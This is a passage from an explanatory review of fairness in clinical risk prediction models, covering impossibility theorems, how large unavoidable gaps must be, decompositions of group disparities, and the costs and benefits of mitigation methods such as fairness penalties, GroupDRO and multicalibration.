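In the second group, detecting 80% of the 100 ill patients produces 80 true alarms. If half of all alarms are true, there must also be 80 false alarms, which is 8.9% of the 900 well patients. A healthy person in the first group is therefore more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as one in the second. Nobody chose the 8.9%, which follows from the base rate, the sensitivity and the positive predictive value (PPV).

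The same steps work for any numbers. If p is the base rate, the share of the whole group that is both ill and flagged is p × sensitivity. For every true alarm there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false ones. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group that is well but flagged, and dividing by 1 − p, the share that is well, gives the false positive rate:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity

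If sensitivity and PPV are the same in both groups, the only factor that can differ is p / (1 − p), the odds of being ill. So the false positive rates must differ unless the base rates are equal or PPV is 100%, meaning there are no false alarms.

A hospital can choose which measure to leave unequal. It could set a false positive rate of 20% in the second group too, with the same sensitivity. That would produce 180 false alarms and 80 true ones, so only 31% of the alarms would be true. It could not combine a 20% false positive rate with a PPV of 50%, because 180 false alarms would require 180 true ones and the group has only 100 ill patients.

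Paulus and Kent give a similar example with two groups whose base rates are 20% and 30%. They assume that flagged patients have the same risk in both groups, and that unflagged patients do too, so a result means the same thing in either group. If the false positive rate is 20% in the first group, it must then be about 39% in the second.

The formula comes from a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a high-risk rating. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right. In the disputed Florida data, 51% of Black defendants and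 39% of White defendants reoffended, so equally reliable ratings had to come with unequal error rates.

### The same conflict for risk scores

Many clinical models give doctors a risk score without a flag, and the conflict arises there too. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions:

- the scores are calibrated within each group;
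- ill patients have the same average score in both groups;
- well patients have the same average score in both groups.

They prove that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly, giving every ill patient a score of 1 and every well patient a score of 0.

The two example groups are enough to show why. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people who are ill, which is 200 in the first group and 100 in the second. Let x be the average score of well patients and y the average score of ill patients. By the other two conditions, x and y are the same in both groups, so

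- first group: 800x + 200y = 200, or 4x + y = 1;
- second group: 900x + 100y = 100, or 9x + y = 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 5x = 0, so x is 0 and y is 1, which means prediction is perfect. If the base rates had been equal, the two equations would have been identical and many values of x and y would have satisfied them.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) extends the result to all three families of fairness measures. When base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can fully satisfy any two of independence, separation and sufficiency. The paper also proves that passing a finite list of fairness tests never certifies a model as fair. If the two groups' data differ at all, the groups will be unequal on some further test, even when base rates are the same. A hospital could therefore always find a fairness test that its model fails, so it is important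 to decide which tests matter.

### How large the gaps must be

The theorems rule out exact equality on every measure at once. Even a gap of half a percentage point counts as unequal, though few clinicians would care about one that small. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which the three conditions can nearly hold only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, but the theorem does not quantify "nearly".

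In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) examine when sensitivity, false positive rate and PPV can all agree between two groups to within a tolerance, such as five percentage points. In the worked example, the three measures cannot all agree to within five points if the first group's figures are held fixed. Even if the second group had a sensitivity of 85% and a false positive rate of 15%, the most favourable values within the tolerance, its PPV would be only 39%, compared with 50% in the first group.

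A better model narrows the gap in false positive rates. If PPV were 80% in both groups and sensitivity were still 80%, those rates would be 5% and 2.2%, a gap of less than 3 points instead of 11, with the base rates unchanged. Bell and colleagues found the same tendency when they counted the workable combinations of error rates by computer. They conclude that with a tolerance of five points, workable combinations usually exist when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differ by 20.

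They also searched five real datasets, mostly on education, income and credit, for a selection of people that would satisfy all three conditions within a small tolerance without lowering PPV. In 29 of 32 combinations of an outcome and a way of grouping people, such a selection existed for at least some list lengths. At least two of the three failures involved outcomes that fewer than one person in eight had, and in one of these the groups' base rates differed by only 6.4 percentage points. This suggests that such selections may be harder to find in medicine, where many diseases are at least as uncommon.

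Such a success can mean little in practice, as the one medical dataset shows. It covers 520 patients from a hospital in Bangladesh, and the model's task is to find those at risk of early diabetes. The base rates are 90% for women and 45% for men, yet the model can stay within the tolerance if it flags only 5% to 10% of the patients. But about 62% of the patients have the condition, so a list that short misses at least five in six of them. This is the main reason the error rates are similar in men and women. Missing so many might be acceptable for a programme with very few places, but it would make the model useless for screening.

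Bell and colleagues searched for selections using the recorded outcomes, which no model has in advance, so a selection that exists may not be one a model could make. They leave open how to find a model that could make it. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a method by Hsu and colleagues (2022) that adjusts a trained model's output to approximately satisfy several fairness criteria.

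For one of the conflicts, the minimum gap is known exactly. Matsui Smola and Smola consider a model that should flag equal shares of both groups and make errors at equal rates. They add the gap in the share flagged to the larger of the two gaps in error rates. This total must be at least the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between sensitivity and the false positive rate. If the model in the example had a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, the minimum would be the base-rate gap of 10 points multiplied by 0.6, or 6 points. The model would match this minimum, flagging 32% of the first group and 26% of the second.

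Whether a gap counts as small also depends on how one measures it. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, prefers ratios to differences, because a small difference can hide disproportionate harm when errors are rare. In the worked example, raising PPV from 50% to 80% shrank the difference in false positive rates by three quarters, but the ratio stayed at 2.25, the ratio of the odds of illness in the two groups. As long as sensitivity and PPV are equal across the groups, no improvement short of perfection changes that ratio. For a harmless extra blood test, the difference is probably the better guide, since very few healthy people are affected in either group. For an involuntary psychiatric hold, a doubled risk of error might be intolerable even if errors were rare.

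Other researchers keep exact equality but weaken one of the requirements. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) require calibrated scores but equal error rates only for the flags, and they work out when both are possible. A clinician would then see calibrated risks, and an ill patient would have the same chance of being flagged in either group. The formula still applies to the flags, so flagged patients would have a higher risk in one group than in the other. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, replace calibration with a weaker condition called Spanning, which can be satisfied alongside equal error rates in nontrivial cases.

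### Whether every criterion matters

An impossibility theorem is alarming only if patients are owed every one of the conflicting criteria. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that they are not owed most of them. He imagines that each person carries a coin, to be flipped once, labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor reports the number on the label as the person's risk. It would be hard to design a fairer predictor. Hedden then divides the people between two rooms, which stand in for social groups, and tests the predictor against eleven fairness criteria. It violates all of them except calibration.

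In a small version of the case, each room has 100 people. In the first room, every coin has a 60% chance of heads. In the second, half the coins have a 90% chance and half have a 30% chance. About 60 people in each room will throw heads, so the base rates are equal. If the predictor forecasts heads whenever the label is above 50%, it forecasts heads for everyone in the first room, and all of the roughly 40 people who throw tails there are false positives. About 40 people in the second room also throw tails, but only about 5 of them had a forecast of heads. The false positive rates are therefore about 100% and 12.5%, although the predictor applied the same rule to every coin.

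Hedden concludes that no statistical criterion, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for fairness. If he is right, the theorems give little reason to think unfairness is unavoidable, because a calibrated model can violate the other criteria without being unfair to anyone.

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply that different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints. Hertweck (2023) explains in a summary of the paper that the coin predictor uses information about the person's own coin, whereas most machine learning predicts one person's outcome from data about others. On this view, Hedden's case does not settle whether the criteria matter for such models.

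The objection is a strong one in medicine. Paulus and Kent point out that nobody can measure a patient's risk the way they measure blood pressure. A model can only estimate it from how often the event happened to other people who resembled the patient, and different ways of defining resemblance often give very different answers. Everyone in the first room really did have a 60% chance, but a clinical model might give everyone in a group a 60% risk because nobody recorded the test result that would have separated the sick from the well. Such a model could be perfectly calibrated and still serve that group badly. Unequal error rates would then be a clue to a correctable fault, even if they do not prove unfairness by themselves.

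Loi, Herlitz and Heidari take a position between the two. They hold that a decision rule is unfair when people who are alike in whatever justifies unequal outcomes have different prospects of benefit or harm. Separation and sufficiency are then competing interpretations of this principle, and the choice between them depends on what justifies the unequal outcomes. If actual illness entitles a patient to a bed, ill patients in every group should have the same chance of getting one, which points to equal sensitivity. If the best available estimate of risk entitles the patient, flagged patients should have the same chance of being ill in every group. A hospital has to decide what entitles patients to care before it can say which gap between groups is a problem.

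Clinicians already make such choices for particular tasks. Gao and colleagues describe an assessment of rapid COVID-19 screening tools for emergency departments. It used equalized odds because missed cases lead to inadequate monitoring and false alarms lead to needless tests. If infection was more common in one group than another, equal error rates would have made a positive result less reliable in the group where it was less common. This seems acceptable if a confirmatory test follows. Paulus and Kent would not treat unequal error rates as a fairness question in decisions where patients do not compete with each other.

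Enforcing the wrong fairness criterion can also do harm. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of diabetes screening. When each patient gets the screening decision that is best given their risk, fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes go unscreened, a smaller share than among White patients. A health system could make the unscreened share 0.7% in both groups by screening White patients above a 0.9% risk and Asian patients above a 2.5% risk. An Asian patient with a 2% risk would then miss a test that a White patient with a 1% risk would get. Some Asian patients would lose a useful test, and some White patients would get a test they are better off without.

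The theorems also don't imply that care must get worse when a hospital adopts a model, because they compare groups with each other, not the model with present care. Suppose doctors working alone found 60% of the ill in both example groups, with as many false alarms as the model raises. Using the model would help ill patients in both groups but still leave the false positive rates unequal. The doctors' judgements are imperfect too, so they must already violate at least one of the criteria.

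### Which part of a gap can be removed

The theorems concern conflicts between measures. Developers more often face the simpler problem of one error rate being higher for one group, and want to know whether more data would help. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) provides a way to think about this.

They compare three predictions for the same patient. The first is the best possible prediction from the variables in the record. The second is the typical prediction that a given type of model would make if developers trained it many times on different samples of patients. The third is the prediction of the one model they actually trained. Noise is the error that remains even in the best possible prediction, because patients with identical records can have different outcomes. Bias, which here has nothing to do with prejudice, is the loss from the typical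 prediction differing from the best one. Variance is the loss from the actual model differing from the typical one. A group's average error is the sum of the three, with suitable weights, so the gap between two groups is

gap = |difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance|

| Part | Where a difference between groups comes from | What reduces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance | Too few patients from one group, or more varied ones | More patients |
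| Bias | A type of model too simple to fit both groups | A more flexible model |
| Noise | Variables that reveal less about one group's outcomes | New or better measurements |

Several of the disparities described earlier fit this scheme. A kidney model trained on very few women is likely to have high variance for women. A pulse oximeter that misreads oxygen levels in patients with dark skin adds noise, because a reassuring reading is less informative for those patients. The differences can also have opposite signs and partly cancel, so removing one may widen the overall gap.

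If the groups differ only in noise, no amount of extra data of the same kind will close the gap. Chen, Johansson and Sontag prove that to close it, developers must either measure something new or accept extra bias or variance, which means predicting less accurately than they could for at least one group. Than derives a similar limit for any loss function. If the lowest achievable error is 10% in one group and 5% in the other, a rule with equal error in both must have an error of at least 10%. Than also identifies finite data and limited models as separate sources of disparity, which correspond roughly to variance and bias. But the result on finite data concerns the worst case, so a particular hospital cannot use it to predict the size of its own gap.

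To separate the parts in practice, Chen, Johansson and Sontag train a model on larger and larger samples and plot each group's error. The curves usually follow the form

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of training examples and the other letters are constants fitted for each group. The first term shrinks towards zero as n grows. The second, δ, is what would remain with unlimited data of the same kind, and it consists of noise plus any bias that the type of model cannot shed.

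They first tried this on census records, with a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. It missed 39% of the high-earning men and 45% of the high-earning women. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 training examples cut this kind of gap by 40%, and the fitted curves suggest that about 4 points would remain with unlimited data. The model also wrongly classed 11% of lower-earning men and 3% of lower-earning women as high earners, and the curves suggest that this 8-point gap would stay about the same even with unlimited data. The formula for unequal base rates would predict a higher false positive rate for men, because a larger share of men than women were high earners.

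Their medical experiment used notes on 25,879 adults in intensive care at a Boston hospital. The model used the notes from the first 48 hours to predict which patients would die in hospital. Group size did not explain the disparities, because Hispanic patients had the lowest error even though they made up only 3.4% of the sample, compared with 71% for White patients. Base rates did not fully explain the disparities either. Similar shares of Hispanic and Black patients died (10.3% and 10.9%), yet their error rates were very different. With more training data, the error fell in every group and some gaps between groups narrowed.

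The team then looked for kinds of patients with especially large gaps. Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 12% to 30% depending on ethnic group, and among heart patients from 5% to 20%. They suggest collecting more records or more variables for such patients, but did not do so, so it is unknown how much of the 18-point range among cancer patients would disappear.

It is hard to tell how much of any gap comes from noise. Developers can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data, but Chen, Johansson and Sontag note that estimating noise reliably requires strong assumptions when there are many variables. A gap that persists as the data grow may come from noise or from an unsuitable type of model. The amount of noise also depends on which variables are recorded. A new blood test, for example, can make an unpredictable outcome predictable. It may also ease the conflict between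 fairness measures, because that conflict disappears as predictions approach perfection, though predictions of most clinical outcomes are still far from perfect.

The method also relies on the recorded outcome being correct, which is a safe assumption for deaths in hospital but not for a diagnosis that doctors miss more often in one group.

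## Can a model be trained to treat groups equally, and who bears the cost?

Developers can equalise almost any single fairness measure between groups if they accept enough losses elsewhere, which may fall on the better-served group, the worse-served group, or both. In some experiments nobody lost, usually because the correction repaired a mistake or gave the model something new to learn from. Developers use such corrections when they can't remove a disparity at its source, for example by choosing a better label.

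### Before, during and after training

A developer can reweight the data before training. In the kidney-injury data described earlier, women made up only 6.38% of patients. Multiplying each woman's error by 7.8 and each man's by 0.53 makes the two sexes count equally in training. Showing the model each woman's record about 15 times as often as each man's has much the same effect. Reweighting changes how much each group's errors count but adds no information, because the data still contains the same number of women.

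During training, a developer can add a penalty for disparity to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = average prediction error + λ × R

R measures the disparity and λ sets how much it counts. With λ = 0, this is ordinary training. If the aim is for ill patients to get similar scores in every group, R can be the sum, over all groups, of the squared difference between the group's average score for ill patients and the average for all ill patients. Suppose ill patients average 0.6 in one group and 0.4 in another of the same size. The overall average is 0.5, so R is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. With λ = 10, the penalty adds 0.2 to the loss, so training will reduce the disparity even if predictions get somewhat worse. R is zero whenever the two averages are equal, whether both are 0.6, 0.5 or 0.4.

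After training, a developer can keep the model's scores unchanged and set a separate threshold for each group. For example, a model might predict lung cancer in two groups of 1,000 patients, with 100 people in each group who will develop the disease. With one threshold for everybody, the model would find 80 of the 100 in group A and 60 of the 100 in group B.

| | Cancers found in A | Cancers found in B | Cancers missed | False alarms | Correct predictions |
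| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same threshold for both | 80 | 60 | 60 | 180 | 88% |
| Lower threshold for B | 80 | 80 | 40 | 270 | 84.5% |
| Higher threshold for A | 60 | 60 | 80 | 130 | 89.5% |

Either correction makes sensitivity equal in the two groups. Lowering B's threshold finds 20 more cancers in B but causes 90 more false alarms among healthy people in B. Raising A's threshold means missing 20 more cancers in A, with no benefit to B.

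Separate thresholds require knowing each patient's group whenever the model is used, while a penalty requires it only during training. *OxEnsemble* (2025) points out that needing the group at the time of use is a problem for imaging, since a scan does not come with a group label.

### Levelling down

The last row of the table is an example of levelling down, which means reaching equality by making results worse for the better-off group without helping the other. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that common fairness methods routinely do this, using a similar lung cancer example.

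They trace the problem to an omission in the definitions. Equal opportunity requires the same sensitivity in every group, but that sensitivity could be 90% or 50%. Developers therefore usually choose the most accurate model among those that are equal enough. In the table, they would choose the higher threshold for A, because accuracy gives a false alarm and a missed cancer the same weight.

More often, the most accurate solution changes who is flagged in both groups. Predictions are least certain for patients whose scores are closest to the threshold, so changing their flags reduces accuracy only slightly. Unflagging some borderline patients in the better-served group and flagging some in the other loses less accuracy than closing the whole gap by flagging more patients in the second group. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory examples of two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn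 and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on income and credit data. In the results they show, the disadvantaged group gained and the advantaged group lost. They also cite an analysis of computer vision methods, most of which reduced average sensitivity for every group.

Their moral objection is strongest in medicine, where a missed cancer harms the patient no matter how many cancers the model misses in other groups. They also argue that levelling down shows too little concern for the people it harms and wastes an opportunity to deal with the cause of the inequality. They object to using a gap as the target when choosing a model, but not to measuring gaps, which can warn that a model is harming one group more than another.

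They propose minimum rate constraints instead, which set a floor for every group. With a floor of 75% sensitivity in the lung cancer example, a developer would lower B's threshold until the model found 75 of the 100 cancers and leave A at 80. A gap of five points would remain, but the model would not miss anyone's cancer just to make the groups equal. *OxEnsemble* also describes such floors as often more appropriate than parity in medicine, and notes that a model can satisfy parity trivially by giving every patient the same answer. Someone still has to choose the floor. If a model can reach it for one group only by raising an unacceptable number of false alarms, that is a good reason not to use the model for that group.

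Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses to a better-off group that do not produce the other group's gain. When a care-management programme has a fixed number of places, giving one to a sicker Black patient means a healthier White patient goes without. This is a transfer rather than levelling down, and whether it is fair depends on who needs the place more.

Equalising the wrong quantity can harm the group it is supposed to help. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a hypothetical treatment whose side effects are more likely in a minority group. A patient's utility, a number for how well things turn out, is −0.4 without treatment, 0 with treatment and no side effects, and −0.8 with treatment and side effects. Treatment is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of side effects is below 50%. To treat equal shares of both groups, doctors would have to treat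 some minority patients whose chance is higher. At a 70% chance, for example, treatment would lower a patient's expected utility from −0.4 to −0.56. Doctors might also have to withhold treatment from majority patients who would have benefited.

### What penalties did in practice

*An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020) is the broadest early test on health records. They used records of 198,644 patients from Stanford's hospitals, about 8.1 million from an American insurance database, and 26,170 from intensive care in Boston. Their neural networks predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, long stays and readmission within 30 days. They compared groups by age, sex, or race and ethnicity, which gave 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute. For each combination they tried six kinds of fairness penalty,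 each at ten weights (λ) between 0.001 and 10.

They measured performance partly by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Without a penalty, the Stanford readmission model was close to calibrated in every group, but its AUROC ranged from 0.66 for Black patients to 0.80 for patients whose race was recorded as "other".

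Penalties usually reduced the disparity they targeted. But stronger penalties on unequal scores among patients with the same outcome made predictions worse for every group, with few exceptions, and generally worsened calibration too. Penalties that pushed all groups towards the same distribution of scores, regardless of outcome, had more varied effects. One such penalty raised the AUROC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. Another penalty, meant to equalise the readmission scores of men and women who did return to hospital, instead increased the disparity from 0.0056 without it to 0.0069 at λ = 10. Pfohl and colleagues caution that a strict limit on disparity might harm performance less than a penalty does.

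Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, found much the same with images. They benchmarked nine methods on the Boston and Stanford X-ray collections for three labels: no finding, collapsed lung and fracture. Some of the methods penalise differences in sensitivity and specificity between groups. When the penalties were strong enough, the gaps closed, but AUROC and calibration became much worse. No group benefited at any penalty strength, because every gain in sensitivity came with a loss of specificity.

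Such losses are to be expected when an ordinary model already predicts nearly as well as its data allow and the remaining gap comes from what Chen, Johansson and Sontag call noise.

The X-ray results also have a weakness, because software again produced the labels. In an earlier evaluation on the Boston collection, the software scored 0.54 out of 1 for "no finding", even lower than at Stanford. Some of the gaps that the penalties closed may have been errors in the labels.

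A developer who accepts approximate equality may not need a penalty. Ganta, Kia and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups*, assessed a model that Mount Sinai in New York planned to use to prompt conversations about patients' goals for end-of-life care. The programme's leaders decided beforehand that one group's rate divided by another's should lie between 0.80 and 1.25. The model was trained without a fairness constraint, yet it met this standard in all six comparisons between racial groups, on 43,274 patients. Sensitivity was 70% for White and Asian patients and 72% for Black patients.

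With a stricter range of 0.90 to 1.11, some comparisons would have failed. For example, 32% of Black patients and 28% of White patients who survived the next six months were flagged as likely to die. The leaders cared more about missed patients than false alarms, since a false alarm leads only to a conversation. There were too few Native American patients to assess. Equal performance also doesn't mean good performance, as only 23% of all flagged patients died within six months.

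### Training for the worst-off group

A different approach, called minimax fairness, is to improve predictions for whichever group has the worst ones. The best model is the one whose highest group error is lowest. This rule permits harming the better-served group if the worst-off group benefits, but such harm gains nothing by itself.

The best-known method is GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation). After each small batch of patients, it gives more weight to the groups with the highest errors, so the next adjustments to the model favour them. Unlike reweighting by size, which helps small groups, GroupDRO helps any group the model predicts badly.

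Zhang and colleagues tested GroupDRO and two methods that look for patients whose outcomes the model predicts badly, without using group labels. None did better for the worst-off group than simply balancing the training data so that each group had an equal share of the examples.

*Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models*, published in January 2026, reports a more favourable result. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. GroupDRO reduced the score for Black patients from 0.367 to 0.197, while a fairness penalty reduced it only to 0.311. The score for the whole cohort stayed at 0.287, and the scores for White and Asian patients became slightly worse. However, predicting a 50% chance of survival for everybody would score 0.25, which is better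 than the ordinary model did for Black patients. That left a lot of room for improvement, and a better starting model might benefit much less.

Researchers are still proposing refinements. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) penalizes the worst disparities across several attributes at once. But newer methods do not always do better in a fair comparison. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared 12 methods on seven image collections. Two of the collections were medical, with about 10,000 and 17,000 images of skin lesions, some malignant. They grouped patients by age in one and by skin tone in the other.

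Their standard is "fairness without harm". For every group, the corrected model's error must be no higher than the ordinary model's:

error of corrected model in group g ≤ error of ordinary model in group g, for every g

They first tuned the ordinary model carefully, a step missing from many earlier comparisons. Most of the specialised methods then failed to beat it reliably. The optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) and its step size affected both accuracy and the gap between groups. Some of the reported success of fairness methods may therefore be due to badly tuned baselines.

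Tan and colleagues also tested large models that process both images and text, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. These had higher average accuracy but still showed gaps between groups, and larger versions were only slightly fairer, if at all. Developers have since released newer models, whose gaps may differ in size.

### Correcting scores subgroup by subgroup

Recalibration adjusts risk scores after training so that they match observed frequencies. Correcting scores for a few large groups may leave them wrong for smaller ones, because scores can be right on average for women and for immigrants but wrong for immigrant women. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires scores to be approximately calibrated for every subgroup in a large collection, including subgroups that overlap.

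A version of the procedure works like this:

1. Divide each subgroup's patients into bands by score, such as 10% to 20%.
2. In each band, compare the average predicted risk with the share of patients who had the event.
3. If the difference is larger than a tolerance α, shift the scores in that band to remove it.
4. Repeat until no difference in any band of any subgroup exceeds α.

Suppose 1,000 immigrant women over 65 have scores between 10% and 20%, with an average of 15%, but 22% of them have the event. The procedure adds seven percentage points to each score. That may disturb the calibration of another subgroup, such as all women over 65, so the steps have to repeat. The repetition eventually ends because every shift reduces the total squared error on the data, here by 1,000 × 0.07², or 4.9. For the same reason, recalibration needn't reduce overall accuracy, whereas a fairness penalty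 often does.

Very small subgroups need to be left out because the outcomes of a few patients can differ from their predicted risk by chance. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* used a tolerance of one percentage point and ignored any band of a subgroup that held less than 0.1% of the sample.

Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, tested an adapted version of the algorithm on two established scores. The Pooled Cohort Equations estimate the risk of heart attack and stroke, and FRAX estimates fracture risk. Each test included more than a million patients, divided into subgroups by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Both scores were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many subgroups. Recalibration reduced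 the variance of the subgroups' average errors by 98.8% for the Pooled Cohort Equations and 94.3% for FRAX.

These are among the largest improvements in this literature, but they concern only calibration. Recalibration does little to help a model identify which members of a subgroup will become ill, and it leaves error rates unequal if base rates differ. It also requires accurate outcome records. If doctors miss fractures in one subgroup, recalibration will lower that subgroup's scores to match the incomplete record.

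Simpler corrections may be enough. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* examined a tool in use at a large New York health system. Logistic recalibration, which fits a new curve to a model's scores, improved calibration overall and across patient subgroups. If a health system does not know which group its patients belong to, it can use attributes that predict group membership as proxies. Bharti (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, reports that correcting a model for proxy groups can substantially reduce the worst possible fairness violations for the true groups.

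### Whether fairness survives a move

Hospitals often buy models trained on data from other hospitals' patients. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined whether a fairness correction still works when a model is used at a different hospital. They trained 3,456 versions of a neural network on the Boston X-rays, then tested them on that collection and on five others, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

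Yang and colleagues studied shortcuts, which are correlations in the training data that have no clinical basis. Neural networks can predict a patient's age, sex and race from a chest X-ray. If enlarged hearts are more common among the older patients in the training data, a network may rely partly on signs of age instead of the size of the heart. The models that encoded more demographic information also tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease.

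One way to discourage shortcuts is to train a second network to guess the patient's group from the first network's internal features, and to train the first network to make those guesses fail. In Boston, an ordinary model for detecting enlarged hearts had a 20-point gap in the rate of missed disease between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The two-network method and GroupDRO both produced models that closed this gap while keeping a similar AUROC.

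That seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who had found that closing gaps made predictions worse. The results differ partly because the two teams counted different things as worse performance. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it can stay high while the risk estimates become less accurate. Yang and colleagues found that, for the "no finding" label, models with smaller gaps in error rates between groups had larger gaps in calibration. These models also did worse on two other measures of overall performance.

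The models with the highest AUROC in Boston also tended to have the highest AUROC at other hospitals, but the fairest models in Boston were often not the fairest elsewhere. In 5 of 16 combinations of label and demographic attribute, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps at the other sites. In three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere. But when the label was fluid around the lungs and the attribute was age, the correlation was almost perfect, at 0.98.

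For example, one model missed disease in almost equal shares of ill men and ill women at Stanford. When it moved to Boston, that error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, so the model was now 3.2 points more likely to miss disease in ill women than in ill men.

Developers usually can't test a model at every hospital that might buy it, so Yang and colleagues looked for a rule to predict how fair a model would be at new sites. On average across 42 tests, fairness gaps at new sites were smaller when they chose the model that encoded the least demographic information than when they chose the one with the smallest gap at the original site.

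More recent evidence casts some doubt on the reasoning behind this rule. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied Rad-DINO, a foundation model (a large network that developers train for general use and then adapt to particular tasks). They kept the network fixed and trained three kinds of add-on to detect eight findings in the Boston X-rays. The most complex add-on encoded race most strongly and was also the most accurate for all eight findings. Its AUROC for pneumonia, for example, was 0.855, compared with 0.791 for the simplest.

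The gains in accuracy did not consistently narrow the gaps between groups. Compared with the simplest add-on, the most complex one narrowed racial gaps for lung lesions but widened them for pneumonia. When Gupta and colleagues restricted the complex add-on to the network's early layers, it encoded race least and produced some of the largest gaps. But they tested one foundation model, only in Boston, and compared AUROC instead of missed disease, so Yang and colleagues' rule may still work at new hospitals. Gupta and colleagues advise checking fairness directly for each task, since neither accuracy nor the encoding of race predicted it.

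Recalibration seems to hold up better when a model is used on new populations. In *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) tested multiaccuracy, a weaker form of multicalibration that corrects each subgroup's average predicted risk but not each band of scores. One experiment used patients from a different place and time, and the other simulated the effects of migration. On the new populations, the correction still reduced the subgroups' average calibration error by 71.8% and its variance by 70.7%.

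The X-ray results may have differed because a risk score might underestimate risk for the same subgroups in many places, while an image shortcut depends on local scanners and patients. The two studies also measured different things. Kapash and colleagues did not show that error rates remain similar after a model is moved, and Yang and colleagues did not test subgroup recalibration.

Retraining on local data does not always solve the problem either. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* tested a model for prolonged opioid use on records from the US health system for veterans. Retraining raised the overall AUROC, but predictions were still worse for patients with severe illnesses or earlier exposure to opioids than for the majority. A hospital therefore needs to check each group separately after retraining, as it would with a new model.

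### When nobody loses

The strongest examples of improvement without levelling down come from giving the model more training data. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, used diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic images. They trained one on real medical images, used it to generate images of particular diseases, in some cases for particular patient groups, and added these to the classifier's training data.

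For chest X-rays, the researchers trained on 201,055 images from Stanford and tested on a collection from the National Institutes of Health. The synthetic images raised the average AUROC for five conditions by 5.2% relative to the baseline and reduced the gap between men and women by 44.6%. On Stanford's patients, the gap between racial groups fell by 31.7%.

The effect on skin images was larger, though the test was more artificial. The team removed images until one sex had at most 100 in the labelled training set. With synthetic images, the model's sensitivity for three kinds of skin cancer was 27.3% higher than the baseline's on American patients and 63.5% higher on Australian ones. In Australia, the gap between the sexes was also 7.5 times smaller. Unlike in the X-ray test, however, the diffusion model had already learned from unlabelled images of the Australian population, so that population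 was not completely new to it.

Synthetic images can help even though they contain nothing that the generator did not learn from real ones, because the generator can learn from images that no doctor has labelled. Ktena and colleagues had 1.8 million such images of lymph node tissue slides. The extra variety can also make a model less dependent on accidental features of a few patients. Synthetic images cannot supply a sign of disease that is missing from the real images, and if the generator draws a disease wrongly for a rare group, the model may learn the mistake. Ktena and colleagues say that synthetic images should supplement the collection of real data and never replace it. *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* applies a similar approach to patient records.

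Developers can also alter real images, for example by rotating them or changing their colours. In Tan and colleagues' benchmark, only this approach consistently narrowed gaps without reducing accuracy. *Drop the shortcuts* also reports that such alterations improve fairness in medical images and make race harder to detect. But Ktena and colleagues found that a common set of random alterations widened the gap between men and women on the Australian skin images. These methods therefore need local testing too.

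Adding variables to the data can have the same benefit as adding patients. Gao and colleagues describe a model that predicted in-hospital death and length of stay for patients with heart failure. Adding information about patients' social circumstances reduced disparities between ethnic groups in who counted as high-risk, without reducing overall accuracy.

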